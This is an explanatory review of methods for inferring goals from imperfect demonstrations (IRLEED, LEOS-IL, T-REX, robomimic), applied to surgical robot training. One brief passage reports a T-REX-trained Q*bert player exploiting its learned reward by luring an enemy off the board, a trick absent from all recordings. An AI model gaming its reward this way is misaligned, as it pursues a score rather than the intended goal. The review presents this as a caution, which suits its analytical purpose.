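In the practical version of their method, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalize large squared biases. In this example, the penalty selects a true reward of 1, the average of the three preferences. IRLEED therefore has the same weakness as averaging trials. If a misleading camera angle lowered everyone's preference for the dot by 2 points, the average would be −1, and IRLEED would wrongly identify the spot on the left as the target.

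In simulated grid worlds, IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better on average than those of standard inverse reinforcement learning. However, the researchers drew the simulated biases at random around zero, so the biases tended to cancel out, which the method requires.

IRLEED also learned to control a simulated moon lander. Trained on noisy and biased demonstrations, it scored 34% more than the best demonstrator, while a standard method scored 19% less. With clean demonstrations, the two methods performed about equally.

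The only human data came from adept players of two Atari games, Space Invaders and Qbert. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined these recordings with demonstrations by a trained program:

| Training data | Space Invaders, standard method | Space Invaders, IRLEED | Qbert, standard method | Qbert, IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 754 | 768 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Humans only | 179 | 123 | 809 | 1,087 |
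| Both | 755 | 910 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

IRLEED made better use of the combined data, but we can learn little about human skill from this result. The human games were recorded as screenshots of web browsers, and their colors and frame rate differed from those of the program's games. Much of the difference that IRLEED attributed to the demonstrators may have come from the recordings. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the inferred rewards only in the grid worlds, and they offer no guarantee that IRLEED recovers rewards better than the standard method.

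*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) introduced ILEED, an earlier method by some of the same researchers that estimates a good policy instead of a reward function. ILEED lets each person's skill vary with the situation, which suits JIGSAWS because surgeons made far more errors in some gestures than in others. But it treats mistakes as actions chosen at random, which poorly describes a trainee pushing the needle sideways. Its tests included simulated grids, chess and a robot task called Square from Robomimic, a study of human demonstrations.

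### Comparing demonstrators with each other

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) allows for mistakes that follow a pattern. It assumes that every recorded action comes from one of two policies, one good and one bad, which all demonstrators share. A person's expertise is the percentage of their actions that come from the good policy.

The method, LEOS-IL, first trains a program to guess who performed each action. Suppose that Ana takes good actions 90% of the time and Ben takes them 10% of the time, and that each contributes the same amount of data. If x is the probability that an action is good, then the probability that Ana performed it is

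P(Ana) = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)

An action that the program attributes to Ana with 70% probability therefore has a 75% chance of being good. If Ana and Ben take an action equally often, the chance is 50%, so the method can't detect a mistake that both make equally often.

The percentages are unknown at first, so the program starts with random ones. It uses them to judge the actions, counts how many of each person's actions now look good, and repeats with the new percentages. If everybody ends up with almost the same percentage, it starts again.

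The program may also reverse the labels, marking the bad policy as good and Ben as the expert. The recordings fit this version just as well. To prevent this, an expert has to judge at least one action, and Pan and colleagues used five. This is a practical example of the reversed goals in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. A single judgment from outside the data is enough to rule them out here only because the method assumes that there are just two policies.

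Pan and colleagues generated all the demonstrations in simulation. They trained programs to control walking and swimming robots, then mixed actions from a fully trained program with actions from an early version of it. They created six demonstrators for each robot, with expertise that either varied widely (10% to 90%) or was uniformly low (5% to 15%).

When the demonstrators' expertise varied widely, the estimates of it were almost perfect. When all the demonstrators had low expertise, the estimates were too high. For one walking robot, the estimates ranked the demonstrators correctly but put the weakest at 18% instead of 5% and the strongest at 29% instead of 15%.

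In a second stage, the robot practices with the estimated quality of each action as its reward, and the program revises its estimates for the demonstrations. In the low-expertise test with a four-legged robot, LEOS-IL scored 5,932, while the next best method without access to the true labels scored 1,473.

These results also relied on knowing the true percentage of good actions. In the second stage, the program selects a fixed share of the actions as its examples of good behavior, and Pan and colleagues set this share to the true percentage. With the four-legged robot, doubling the share from 10% to 20% cut the score from 5,932 to 1,757, while halving it to 5% made little difference. Someone using the method on human data would have to guess the share, and would do better to guess low.

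Surgical data would be a harder test. In JIGSAWS, the novices departed from the accepted order in no particular pattern, so they probably don't share one bad policy. The first stage also relies on recognizing who performed an action, and surgeons differ in tempo and personal habits as well as in quality. If the two experts have an unusual but harmless way of dropping the suture, the program could treat it as a sign of expertise.

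Pan and colleagues also describe an earlier method, VILD, which infers a reward function together with each person's skill. It assumes that people intend the best action but carry it out with some error, and that the amount of error varies from person to person. This is reasonable when mistakes come from a shaky hand, but it doesn't account for people who plan the wrong action.

### False beliefs about the controls

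*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models people who choose sensible actions but misunderstand what those actions will do.

Suppose a robot's instrument moves one third as far as the operator's hand, but a trainee thinks it moves a quarter as far. To reach a dot 10 mm away in one quick movement, the trainee moves their hand 40 mm, and the instrument goes 13.3 mm. An observer who assumes the trainee understands the robot would infer a target 3.3 mm beyond the dot.

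If the observer knows that the trainee was aiming for the dot, the observer can infer the false belief from the movement, because 10 mm is a quarter of 40 mm. The observer can then use this belief to interpret other movements. If the trainee later moves the hand 60 mm toward an unknown target, the instrument moves 20 mm, but the trainee was probably aiming for a point 15 mm away.

Reddy and colleagues' method follows the same two steps. It first finds the beliefs that best explain people's actions in tasks with known rewards, then holds those beliefs fixed while inferring the reward in a new task. Both steps use the softmax rule, but calculate the value of each action from what the person expects to happen.

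One known task isn't enough to infer what a person believes their actions do, because if they are always trying to reach the same target, their behavior fits the belief that every action leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets, and they sometimes also assume that people's beliefs are fairly close to the truth.

In tests on simulated people in a grid world, the two-step method recovered accurate rewards, while a standard method that assumed the people's beliefs were correct did not. A third method, which tried to learn the rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than guessing but much worse than the two-step method. The two-step method's advantage seems to come mostly from its use of tasks with known goals.

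Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, so there were nine tasks with known goals. The players often crashed, and their actions made more sense if they believed the game ran slower than it did.

Reddy and colleagues used this to help the players. For each action, their program worked out where the player expected the lander to go, then fired whichever thrusters would take it there. The players landed successfully more often and crashed less. They also rated the statement "My intended actions were carried out" at 5.25 out of 7 on average with help and 2.75 without it.

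The ratings are useful because the players themselves judged whether the program had correctly inferred what they meant to do. But the help also slowed the lander by 30%, which might have made the game easier and the controls feel more responsive even if the estimated beliefs were wrong. Giving another group the same slowdown without the estimated beliefs would have tested this.

The method works best when beliefs stay the same and are simple to describe. Reddy and colleagues represented them with at most seven numbers in the continuous tasks. Trainees learn as they practice, so their beliefs may change between the first suturing trial and the fifth. Soft tissue and thread would also need a more complicated description than a lander's speed and engine power.

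Kim and colleagues' method for learning from ignorant travelers avoids estimating beliefs, but needs a limit on how badly each person performs.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) goes further than Reddy and colleagues by learning the whole connection between goals and behavior from examples. It trains a model on demonstrations with known rewards, then uses the model to predict the rewards behind new demonstrations. Researchers don't have to decide in advance whether mistakes come from noise, bias or false beliefs. However, the new demonstrators have to make mistakes in the same way as those in the training examples, so a model trained on experts could infer the wrong goals for novices.

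### Comparing the methods

The methods need different information, and only some of them have been tried on people:

| Method | Model of error | Information needed | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Burdick | Less skilled people have a different reward function | Expert labels, a noise level, and the effects of actions | JIGSAWS surgeons |
| Carreno-Medrano and colleagues | Random choice noise | A list of possible aims, and the effects of actions | Six people, one trip each |
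| ILEED | Random actions, more often in some situations | Who gave each demonstration | Robomimic's Square task |
| IRLEED | A biased view of a shared reward, plus noise | Who gave each demonstration, and biases that roughly cancel | Adept players of two Atari games |
| Pan and colleagues | A shared bad policy mixed with a shared good one | Who gave each demonstration, at least one expert judgment, and a rough share of good actions | None |
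| Reddy and colleagues | False beliefs about the controls, plus noise | Several tasks with known goals, and the true effects of actions | Twelve players of Lunar Lander, but rewards inferred only in simulation |

JIGSAWS records which surgeon performed each trial, so researchers could try ILEED or IRLEED on it without collecting new data. But they would have no way to check the inferred goals.

Reddy and colleagues' approach would need new recordings, but having surgeons touch marked dots before suturing could test both their steadiness and their beliefs about the controls. If the dots were at different distances and in different directions, consistent misses would suggest a false belief about the controls. The exercise wouldn't reveal mistaken beliefs about how a needle should pass through tissue.

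## What do ratings, rankings and comments add?

Pan and colleagues' program needed an expert to judge only a few actions. Someone who compares whole trials can supply much more information. A learning program can turn those comparisons into a reward function without modeling the performer's mistakes. However, that function describes what the judge values, which may differ from what the performer wanted.

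### Learning a reward function from ranked trials

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced a method called T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. It starts with a set of trials and a ranking from worst to best. A neural network gives every state a reward, and training adjusts the network until the better trials have the larger totals. For two trials, A and B, the probability that the judge prefers A is

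P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) and R(B) are the summed rewards of the two trials. If they are 5 and 3, the probability is 148.4 / (148.4 + 20.1), or 88%.

This is the softmax choice rule with T = 1, applied to the judge's choice between trials instead of the performer's choice between actions. The noise in the formula therefore reflects the judge's choices. T-REX doesn't assume that the performer's actions were good, so it doesn't have to explain a clumsy entry as something the performer wanted. It uses only the states, so it doesn't need a record of the actions.

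A ranking also rules out some of the absurd explanations that fit any behavior. If a reward function gives every state a value of 0, the formula gives each trial in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, so every ranked pair is evidence against that function. A reversed reward function fits the rankings even worse, because it predicts the opposite order.

Twelve ranked trials provide only 66 pairs, which is very few for training a neural network. T-REX therefore cuts the trials into short clips, gives each clip the rank of its trial, and compares thousands of pairs of clips. Some of these ranks are wrong, because a poor trial can contain a good clip. For most of the video games they tested, Brown and colleagues also chose pairs in which the clip from the better trial never started earlier than the clip from the worse one. This makes the network more likely to reward progress through the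 game.

### Going beyond the best trial

Suppose a judge ranks three stitches that come out 6, 4 and 2 mm from the dot, preferring the closer ones. A reward function that subtracts one point per millimeter of distance from the dot fits this ranking, and it is highest at the dot itself, which none of the stitches hit. A robot that copied the best stitch would miss by 2 mm, but one that practiced with this reward function could learn to hit the dot.

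Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games, using 12 recordings per game of a partly trained program playing. They trained a network to learn a reward function from the ranked recordings, with the score hidden from it, and then trained a new player to maximize that reward. The new player outscored the best recording in seven of the games. In Breakout, it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best recording. These figures somewhat overstate typical performance because they come from the best of three training runs.

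They also used recordings of human novices playing five games:

| Game | Novices' average | Best novice recording | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 440 | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 290 | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 2,864 | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms Pacman | 818 | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,275 | 2,600 | 0 |

This is good evidence that a program can learn from unskilled people and then outperform them. But the rankings came from the true scores, so they contained no mistakes. Brown and colleagues point out that both failures involve navigating a maze and balancing several objectives, such as collecting objects while avoiding enemies. Suturing also has several objectives, though it has no maze.

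The same ranking can also support very different extrapolations. Suppose that the three stitches differed in other ways too:

| Stitch | Distance from the dot | Strongest pull on the thread | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 6 mm | 3 newtons | 30 s |
| Middle | 4 mm | 2 newtons | 25 s |
| Best | 2 mm | 1 newton | 20 s |

Ranking the stitches by accuracy, gentleness or speed alone gives the same order as the judge's ranking. A robot that maximized accuracy would hit the dot, but one that maximized gentleness might never pull the thread through, and one that maximized speed might put the needle in the wrong place. More stitches of the same kind wouldn't help show which quality to maximize. The judge would have to rank stitches that are better in one quality but worse in another, such as a slow, accurate stitch and a fast, inaccurate one.

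T-REX sometimes failed to infer the right goal. In Pong, the learned reward function favored long, close games. In Q*bert, the player trained on the learned rewards scored 40 times as much as the best recording T-REX was given, even though those rewards matched the true score poorly. The player did this by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the recordings. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the program has inferred the right goal.

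Rankings also don't show how much better one trial is than another. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, prove that with three ranked trials, the pairwise formula pushes the middle total to halfway between the other two. If the network were flexible enough, JIGSAWS trials rated 10, 11 and 28 would get evenly spaced totals.

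Chen and colleagues criticized D-REX, a successor to T-REX that creates its own ranking. D-REX trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, adds random actions to it, and ranks the resulting trials on the assumption that more randomness makes them worse. Chen and colleagues instead estimate how quickly performance falls as randomness increases, and fit the reward function to that curve. For a simulated four-legged robot, their learned rewards correlated at 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.62 for D-REX.

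They also taught a real robot a table tennis stroke that returned the ball 32% faster and with 40% more topspin than the user's demonstrations. A table tennis player probably wants that, but a surgeon who demonstrates a quick stitch may not want a faster one.

Adding noise can't correct a consistent mistake either. If a trainee always enters 2 mm early, D-REX ranks the unaltered early entry above the noisier versions, so it treats the mistake as the goal.

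### Ranked trials in surgery

Electrocautery uses an electrically heated instrument to cut tissue or stop bleeding. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (Karimi, Ho and colleagues, 2024) used T-REX to teach a robot where to move the instrument.

The first two tasks were simulated. In one, the robot had to touch two spheres in either order, and each vanished when touched. In the other, a flap of tissue was attached to a flat surface at one hidden point, and the robot had to locate that point from the shape of the lifted flap. A depth camera recorded the visible surfaces as a cloud of points, which a neural network compressed into 256 numbers. The learned reward depended on these numbers and the position of the instrument's tip.

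A motion planner, not human novices, produced the imperfect trials in these experiments. At each step, it chose at random whether to head for an attachment point or for some other place. The researchers ranked the trials in simulation rather than by eye, using a reward function they wrote that gave more points the closer the tip was to an attachment point. They gave the learning program only the rankings.

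The trained robot succeeded in about 80% of attempts at each task, close to the 85% and almost 90% achieved by robots trained directly on the researchers' own reward function. The paper reports a 64% improvement over imitation learning in the sphere task and a 45% improvement in the tissue task.

Those gains are surprising because the imitation policies in this comparison had copied perfect demonstrations, but practice may explain much of the difference. The T-REX robot practiced, with 450 simulated copies running at once, and the imitation policies did not. Brown and colleagues' experiments included an imitation method that also practices, and comparing T-REX with that method would have been more informative here.

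Karimi and colleagues found that reaching 80% success took about 6,525 comparisons for the sphere task and 815 for the tissue task. Fully ranking 30 trials yields 435 comparisons, so collecting this many takes less work than it might seem. The 39 suturing trials in JIGSAWS would yield 741, minus any ties. However, these would all come from one surgeon's ratings, and the robot would still need a simulator to practice suturing.

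The researchers then tried the tissue policy on a real robot with two pieces of bovine muscle. The policy proposed 200 paths, and the robot followed the one with the highest learned reward. It reached the attachment point and cut the tissue in five of seven trials. In the other two it stopped just short, apparently because the real tissue looked too different from the simulated tissue. A separate, hand-written motion did the cutting, so the five successes show only that the robot had learned where to cut. With only seven trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 29% to 96%.

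The experiments show that T-REX can recover a known goal from erratic trials when the ranking is correct, but not how well it would work when trainees make systematic mistakes or human judges misrank trials. Karimi and colleagues leave for future work a study of how well non-experts rank trials.

### Can crowds replace expert raters?

Surgeons have little time to compare hundreds of videos, so researchers have tried paying members of the public to rate them online. This works well for simple exercises. White, Kowalewski and colleagues (2015), in *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skill*, filmed 49 surgeons doing two bench exercises with a robot, and had 30 crowd workers and three experts rate each video. The crowd's average scores agreed closely with the experts'. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.84 for one exercise and 0.92 for the other. Polin, Siddiqui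 and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing*, found correlations of 0.75 to 0.91 between crowd and expert scores across five similar drills.

Crowds do much worse on complicated operations. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) asked 149 volunteers to rate videos of 15 surgeons removing a prostate in a simulator. The volunteers told novices from experienced surgeons in only one of the three parts of the operation. They also said whether they would trust each surgeon to operate on them:

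| Surgeon in the video | Volunteers who would trust them |
|---|---|
| Novice | 49% |
| Experienced in other robotic operations | 52% |
| Experienced in this operation | 52% |

The two expert raters could tell the novices from the surgeons experienced in this operation, but unlike the volunteers, they had been trained in rating. Olsen and colleagues suggest that earlier studies made the groups too easy to tell apart, because the exercises were simple and the novices were far less skilled than the experts.

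Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, found similarly poor agreement between crowd and expert scores for real operations to remove the esophagus. On a scale from 4 to 20, both groups' scores averaged 14.34, but the experts' scores for individual clips ranged from 7.5 to 19.5 and the crowd's only from 12.8 to 15.6. Averaging scores from more than 30 people narrows the range in any case, but the crowd also ranked the clips differently. The intraclass correlation between the two groups' scores, a measure of agreement, was 0.18 for individual clips and 0.42 for whole operations.

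The complexity of the operation may not be the whole explanation. Olsen and colleagues note that in an earlier study, *Measuring to Improve* (Ghani, Miller and colleagues, 2016), crowds did detect differences in skill in videos of real prostate operations. Sometimes there is also no expert consensus for a crowd to match. *Crowdsourced assessment of ureteroscopy with laser lithotripsy video feed does not correlate with trainee experience* reports that five experts who rated kidney stone procedures showed almost no agreement on overall skill.

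T-REX can work well even when many comparisons are wrong. Brown and colleagues had crowd workers compare recordings of the eight Atari games and used the most common of six answers for each pair. These answers were right for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still outscored the best recording in five games. In Beam Rider, it scored 3,457, against 1,332 for the best recording, although 63% of the comparisons were right. In Enduro, where 59% were right, it scored almost nothing.

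Biases that the raters share are a bigger problem, because they don't cancel out over many pairs. Besides the bias toward faster videos, Kelly found that surgeons who took longer received lower crowd scores on average. A reward function learned from such ratings would probably favor speed, even if none of the surgeons were trying to hurry.

### The rater's goal and the performer's goal

Brown and colleagues describe T-REX as inferring the demonstrator's intent, which makes sense in their basic setup because the demonstrator also ranks the trials. In JIGSAWS and the crowd studies, people other than the demonstrator rate the trials.

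Suppose that a surgeon performs two suturing trials of four stitches each. In the quick trial, which takes 60 seconds, two stitches come out at the dot. In the careful trial, which takes 90 seconds, all four do. The surgeon regards the exercise as a speed drill, but the rater cares mostly about accuracy:

| Person | Points per accurate stitch | Points lost per 30 seconds | Quick trial | Careful trial | Chance of preferring the careful trial |
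|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 95% |
| Surgeon | 1 | 3 | −4 | −5 | 27% |

T-REX would learn the rater's values from their rankings. With more trials, it would estimate those values more accurately, but it wouldn't detect that the surgeon had a different goal.

This is often fine in practice, because a hospital would want its robot to suture the way a good rater recommends. It is a mistake only when someone treats the result as evidence of what the surgeon wanted. Karimi and colleagues say that their learned reward function captures the intention of the demonstrations, but the demonstrations came from a planner that picks its destinations at random and has no such intention, so the program recovered the researchers' own ranking formula.

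One easy improvement would be to have surgeons rank their own trials. Ranking five trials gives ten pairwise comparisons. If a surgeon prefers the quick trials and the rater prefers the accurate ones, they probably value different things. The surgeon might also have missed an error that the rater saw, so it would help to show surgeons the videos before they rank. Even then, they may judge their old trials by standards they learned later.

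### Order of practice

People usually get better at what they are trying to do, so the order of their trials gives a rough ranking without extra labeling. This ranking comes from the performer's own efforts rather than from a rater.

Suppose a trainee's needle enters 4 mm before the dot in the first trial, 2 mm before it in the second and 1 mm before it in the third. A method that averages the trials would infer a target 2.3 mm before the dot, but the trend suggests a target at or near the dot. Improvement can therefore reveal an error that every trial shares, as long as the error is shrinking. If the needle entered 2 mm before the dot every time, there would be no trend to reveal the error.

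Brown and colleagues took recordings of simulated robots learning to move and ranked the recordings by when the program had produced them, rather than by performance. With the weakest recordings of a hopping robot, the robot trained with T-REX traveled 10.7 units using the order of practice and 15.1 using the true ranking, compared with 3.7 in the best recording. Ranking by order of practice failed badly with one set of recordings of a four-legged robot, where the trained robot traveled 1.3 units compared with 54.6 in the best recording, but the true ranking did little better.

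Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, use changes in behavior more directly. They assume that the learner has a reward function and is getting better at maximizing it. After each round of practice, the learner's new policy follows the softmax choice rule, but with Q(a) as the total reward that the learner expects from taking action a now and then carrying on with their old habits. (It also includes a bonus for varied behavior.) Jacq and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the old policy, the new policy and T can calculate a reward for each action:

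r(a) = T ln P(a) + Tγ D

P(a) is the action's probability under the new policy, D measures how much the learner's behavior has changed in the situations that follow the action, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The formula gives rewards with the same best policy as the original rewards, though it doesn't recover the originals exactly.

The second term matters for novices. Suppose a trainee with T = 1 now backs out of a slanted entry 73% of the time. The first term alone makes backing out worth 1 point more than pushing on. But the trainee used to fumble the second attempt, which made backing out less attractive. If the trainee has since improved at that attempt, so that D is 0.5 after backing out and 0 after pushing on, the gap rises to about 1.5 points. The method therefore infers a stronger preference for a clean entry, because the trainee had a good reason to push on sometimes.

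Jacq and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world where the best possible score was 5.68. The observer watched a simulated learner improve, inferred a reward function, and then used it to find a policy:

| How the learner improved | Improvements observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the method assumes | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| By a related method | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
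| By Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| By random steps toward the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer usually did better than the learner, even when the learner didn't improve in the way the method assumes. It also did better with three of four simulated robots. With the fourth, a hopping robot, the observer ended up worse than the learner had been at the start. Jacq and colleagues suspect that because this robot often fell over early in training, the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding. With surgical data, the same kind of error might lead the method to infer that dropping the needle is one of a beginner's goals.

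Later methods make strong assumptions about how people learn. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) first assumes that an observer can see the learner's policy parameters after each update. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the states and actions, but it assumes a particular learning rule and requires the learning rate, which nobody knows for a surgeon.

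### Are five repetitions enough?

JIGSAWS seems to have enough data for this approach, but its surgeons may improve too little across their trials. Jacq and colleagues used five snapshots of a simulated four-legged robot as it learned, each with 2,048 state-action pairs. A JIGSAWS surgeon has up to five suturing trials of about 2,700 rows each. But the robot practiced for about 330,000 steps between snapshots, while a surgeon makes about four stitches per trial. In the skittles experiments, adults were still improving after hundreds of throws. Any improvement over 20 stitches is likely to be small, and the experts may not improve at all.

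Small improvements are hard to see because performance varies from trial to trial. Suppose that a surgeon's expected rating rises by one point with each repetition, and that individual ratings vary around this with a standard deviation of 3:

| Trials compared | Chance that the later one is better |
|---|---|
| One repetition apart | 59% |
| Two apart | 68% |
| Three apart | 76% |
| Four apart | 83% |

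The order of practice would be right for about 68% of all pairs. That is within the range of the crowd's accuracy on the Atari games, so it might still be useful. But with one of the 40 suturing trials missing, the eight surgeons would provide only 76 pairs for that task.

Practice also changes things the surgeon isn't trying to change. People tend to speed up as an exercise becomes familiar, so a program could infer that speed was the goal. They may also get tired or bored and do worse. Five repetitions are probably too few to separate these effects from deliberate improvement. Recordings of trainees over months would be much better, especially if they included someone's account of what each trainee was working on.

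### What trainers say during operations

Comments can be more specific than ratings because they refer to a particular moment. The main collection comes from 33 real robotic operations in which the surgeons wore microphones. It contains about 4,200 comments that trainers made to change what a trainee was doing or thinking.

In *Multi-Modal Self-Supervised Learning for Surgical Feedback Effectiveness Assessment* (2024), annotators recorded whether the trainee responded to each comment with an immediate change in behavior, a spoken acknowledgment or a request for clarification. Trainees changed their behavior after 44% of the comments. Annotators also noted whether the trainer then approved or disapproved.

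*A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4o to score each comment on six qualities: encouragement, urgency, actionability, timeliness, clarity and reflection. A second program used these scores to predict whether the trainee would change what they were doing. Given one comment that led to a change and one that didn't, it would rate the first as more likely to do so 75% of the time.

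The rate of behavior change rose by 24% for each extra point a comment scored for timeliness on a five-point scale. It fell by 28% for each extra point scored for encouraging the trainee to reflect, but those comments were 34% more likely to get a spoken acknowledgment. Those conversations might be a good place to look for trainees explaining what they had been trying to do, which the annotations don't record.

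A change in behavior after a comment is weak evidence about the original goal, because trainees usually do as they are told. Suppose a needle is about to enter left of the dot and the trainer says to move it right. A trainee who was aiming for the dot might comply 95% of the time, and one who had chosen the left side on purpose might comply 85% of the time. Compliance raises the odds that the needle's position was a mistake by only 12%, whereas ignoring the instruction would triple the odds that it was deliberate. But the 56% of comments without a change in behavior include praise and questions, so most of them probably aren't refusals.

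The comments show what the trainer wanted, but they often leave out the details. A remark such as "a bit more to the left" makes sense only to someone watching the operation. In *Generating Natural-Language Surgical Feedback*, Nasriddinov, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) extracted the instrument, action and tissue from each comment where possible. After they grouped similar terms and dropped rare ones, 8% of the comments had a usable label for the instrument, 21% for the action and 12% for the tissue.

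Nasriddinov and colleagues then had GPT-4o write its own comments from short video clips. They compared these with the trainer's comments on a scale where 1 meant opposite or unsafe, 3 acceptable and 5 a perfect match. The average score was 2.17 from video alone and 2.44 when GPT-4o also received another program's predictions of the instrument, action and tissue. The share of acceptable comments rose from 21% to 42%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do considerably better, but a perfect score would still mean matching the trainer's view of what should happen next.

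### Commentary and narration in Ego-Exo4D

The coaches in Ego-Exo4D critique recorded performances, which avoids the problem of compliance because the performer can't react to their comments. Several coaches review each video, so researchers can also see where the coaches disagree. If one coach objects to a cook's thick slices and another praises them, the slices may be a matter of taste rather than a mistake.

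Performers' reports of their own mistakes supply some of the missing information, because every mistake implies something about the goal. A cook who reports having burned the onions was presumably not trying to brown them that much. If a coach criticizes something that the performer doesn't report, the performer may have done it on purpose or not noticed it.

The narrated recordings also include the performers' reasons. To test a method for inferring goals, researchers could hide the narration, have a program infer the goal from the video and the coaches' comments, and compare its answer with the performer's explanation. A surgical version would need little extra equipment, since microphones in the operating room already record the trainers' comments. Someone would only have to ask the trainees what they had been trying to do, preferably before the trainer told them what they should have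 done.

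## What do surgical robots learn from demonstrations of uneven skill?

The best-known recent surgical robots copy people's actions without inferring a goal. The electrocautery robot is an exception because it learned a reward function from ranked trials. Imitation learning usually adjusts a policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

### What copying does with mistakes

A policy trained this way reproduces mistakes about as often as they occur in the recordings. Suppose that novices and experts each record 100 stitches, and the needle goes in at a slant in 30 of the novices' stitches and 10 of the experts'. The novices back out of 62% of their slanted entries and the experts back out of 88%, so together they back out of about 27 of the 40, or 69%. A policy that follows these frequencies will also back out of about 69% of its slanted entries. That rate is closer to the novices'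 than to the experts', although experts made half the stitches, because novices supplied most of the examples of what to do after a slanted entry.

A policy that always picks the most frequent action in the demonstrations can remove an occasional mistake, but it can also repeat a common one every time. In the JIGSAWS suturing trials, the instrument left the camera's view in 120 of 163 left-hand pulls, so this policy would always pull it out of view.

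A copying policy connects what the robot senses to what a person did next, without representing the goal. The helicopter algorithm at least estimated an intended path behind the noisy flights. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a robot that removes the appendix. If the policy was given a measurement of how far the robot's jaws were open, it learned to keep closing them because they were already closing, so the researchers left that measurement out.

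Small copying errors also accumulate. If a robot has a 1% chance at each step of drifting into a situation that no demonstrator met, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. The policy has no example to copy in that situation, whereas someone who understood the goal could work out what to do.

### Robomimic

The standard test of learning from demonstrations of uneven skill comes from general robotics. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, a set of tasks and recordings. Six people remotely controlled a simulated robot arm, and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. Two were experienced ("better"), two adequate and two inexperienced ("worse"). One experienced operator separately recorded 200 demonstrations.

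In the task called Square, the robot has to place a square nut on a rod. The goal is known, and the six people's demonstrations all succeeded, so the groups differ only in how they got there. The table shows how often the trained policies succeeded:

| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Policy without memory | Policy with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two worse | 100 | 22% | 39% |
| Two adequate | 100 | 27% | 45% |
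| Two better | 100 | 59% | 66% |
| Worse and better | 200 | 47% | 73% |
| Adequate and better | 200 | 57% | 74% |
| All six | 300 | 53% | 78% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 79% | 84% |

Adding the worse operators' demonstrations to those of the better operators lowered the success rate of the policy without memory by 12 points but raised that of the policy with memory by 7. This may be because a policy with memory can use the last few seconds to identify whose style it is following and continue in that style, while a policy that uses only the current observation may switch between styles.

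The figures are somewhat inflated, because Mandlekar and colleagues tested many saved versions of each policy in the simulator and reported the best result. When they instead chose the version that best predicted unseen demonstrations, success rates were 10% to 100% lower.

They also tried a dataset in which one operator gave two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, putting a can in the correct bin in one and throwing it outside the bin in the other. The two copying policies succeeded in 64% and 70% of attempts. Two other programs used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings and a reward without any practice. They succeeded in only 45% and 6% of attempts even though the reward marked which demonstrations had succeeded, so a program that is given the goal can't necessarily use it.

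The operator threw the cans on purpose, so the throws were not really mistakes. In each pair, the same person pursued two different goals with equal skill, and only the success label showed which goal the robot was supposed to learn.

### The value of a less skilled demonstration

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, used robomimic to measure how many demonstrations by worse operators it takes to replace those by better ones. On the Square task, with a 25-second time limit, the ratio was 1.55 to 1, so 62 demonstrations by the worse operators could replace 40 by the better ones. With a 100-second limit, the ratio fell to 1.11.

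Most of the difference on Square was therefore slowness that the policies had copied. The worse operators took 1.74 times as long as the better ones to get from a successful grasp to the goal, and policies trained on their demonstrations took 1.95 times as long. The inexperienced operators probably weren't trying to be slow, but the policy couldn't separate their pace from the task. In Can, where the robot moves a can between bins, more time helped less, and the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61.

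Mixing the groups made the demonstrations less useful. If each demonstration had been as useful as it was in an unmixed set, an evenly mixed set would have needed 1.22 times as many demonstrations as an all-better set. It needed 13% more than that. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, the mixed set did worse than the all-worse set, at 47% compared with 52%.

Part of the problem seems to be differences in style rather than skill. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on one of the two better operators outperformed those trained on both. The gap was large enough to raise a 40% success rate to about 55%. The single experienced operator's advantage in the robomimic table may therefore come partly from consistency.

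Worse demonstrations that a team already has can still be useful. Guo and colleagues estimate that adding 40 of them to 40 better ones is worth about 18 extra better ones. But worse demonstrations take nearly twice as long to record as better ones. For a team building a new dataset, hiring the worse operators saves money at the 25-second limit only if they earn less than about a third of the better operators' hourly pay.

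### Selecting demonstrations by quality

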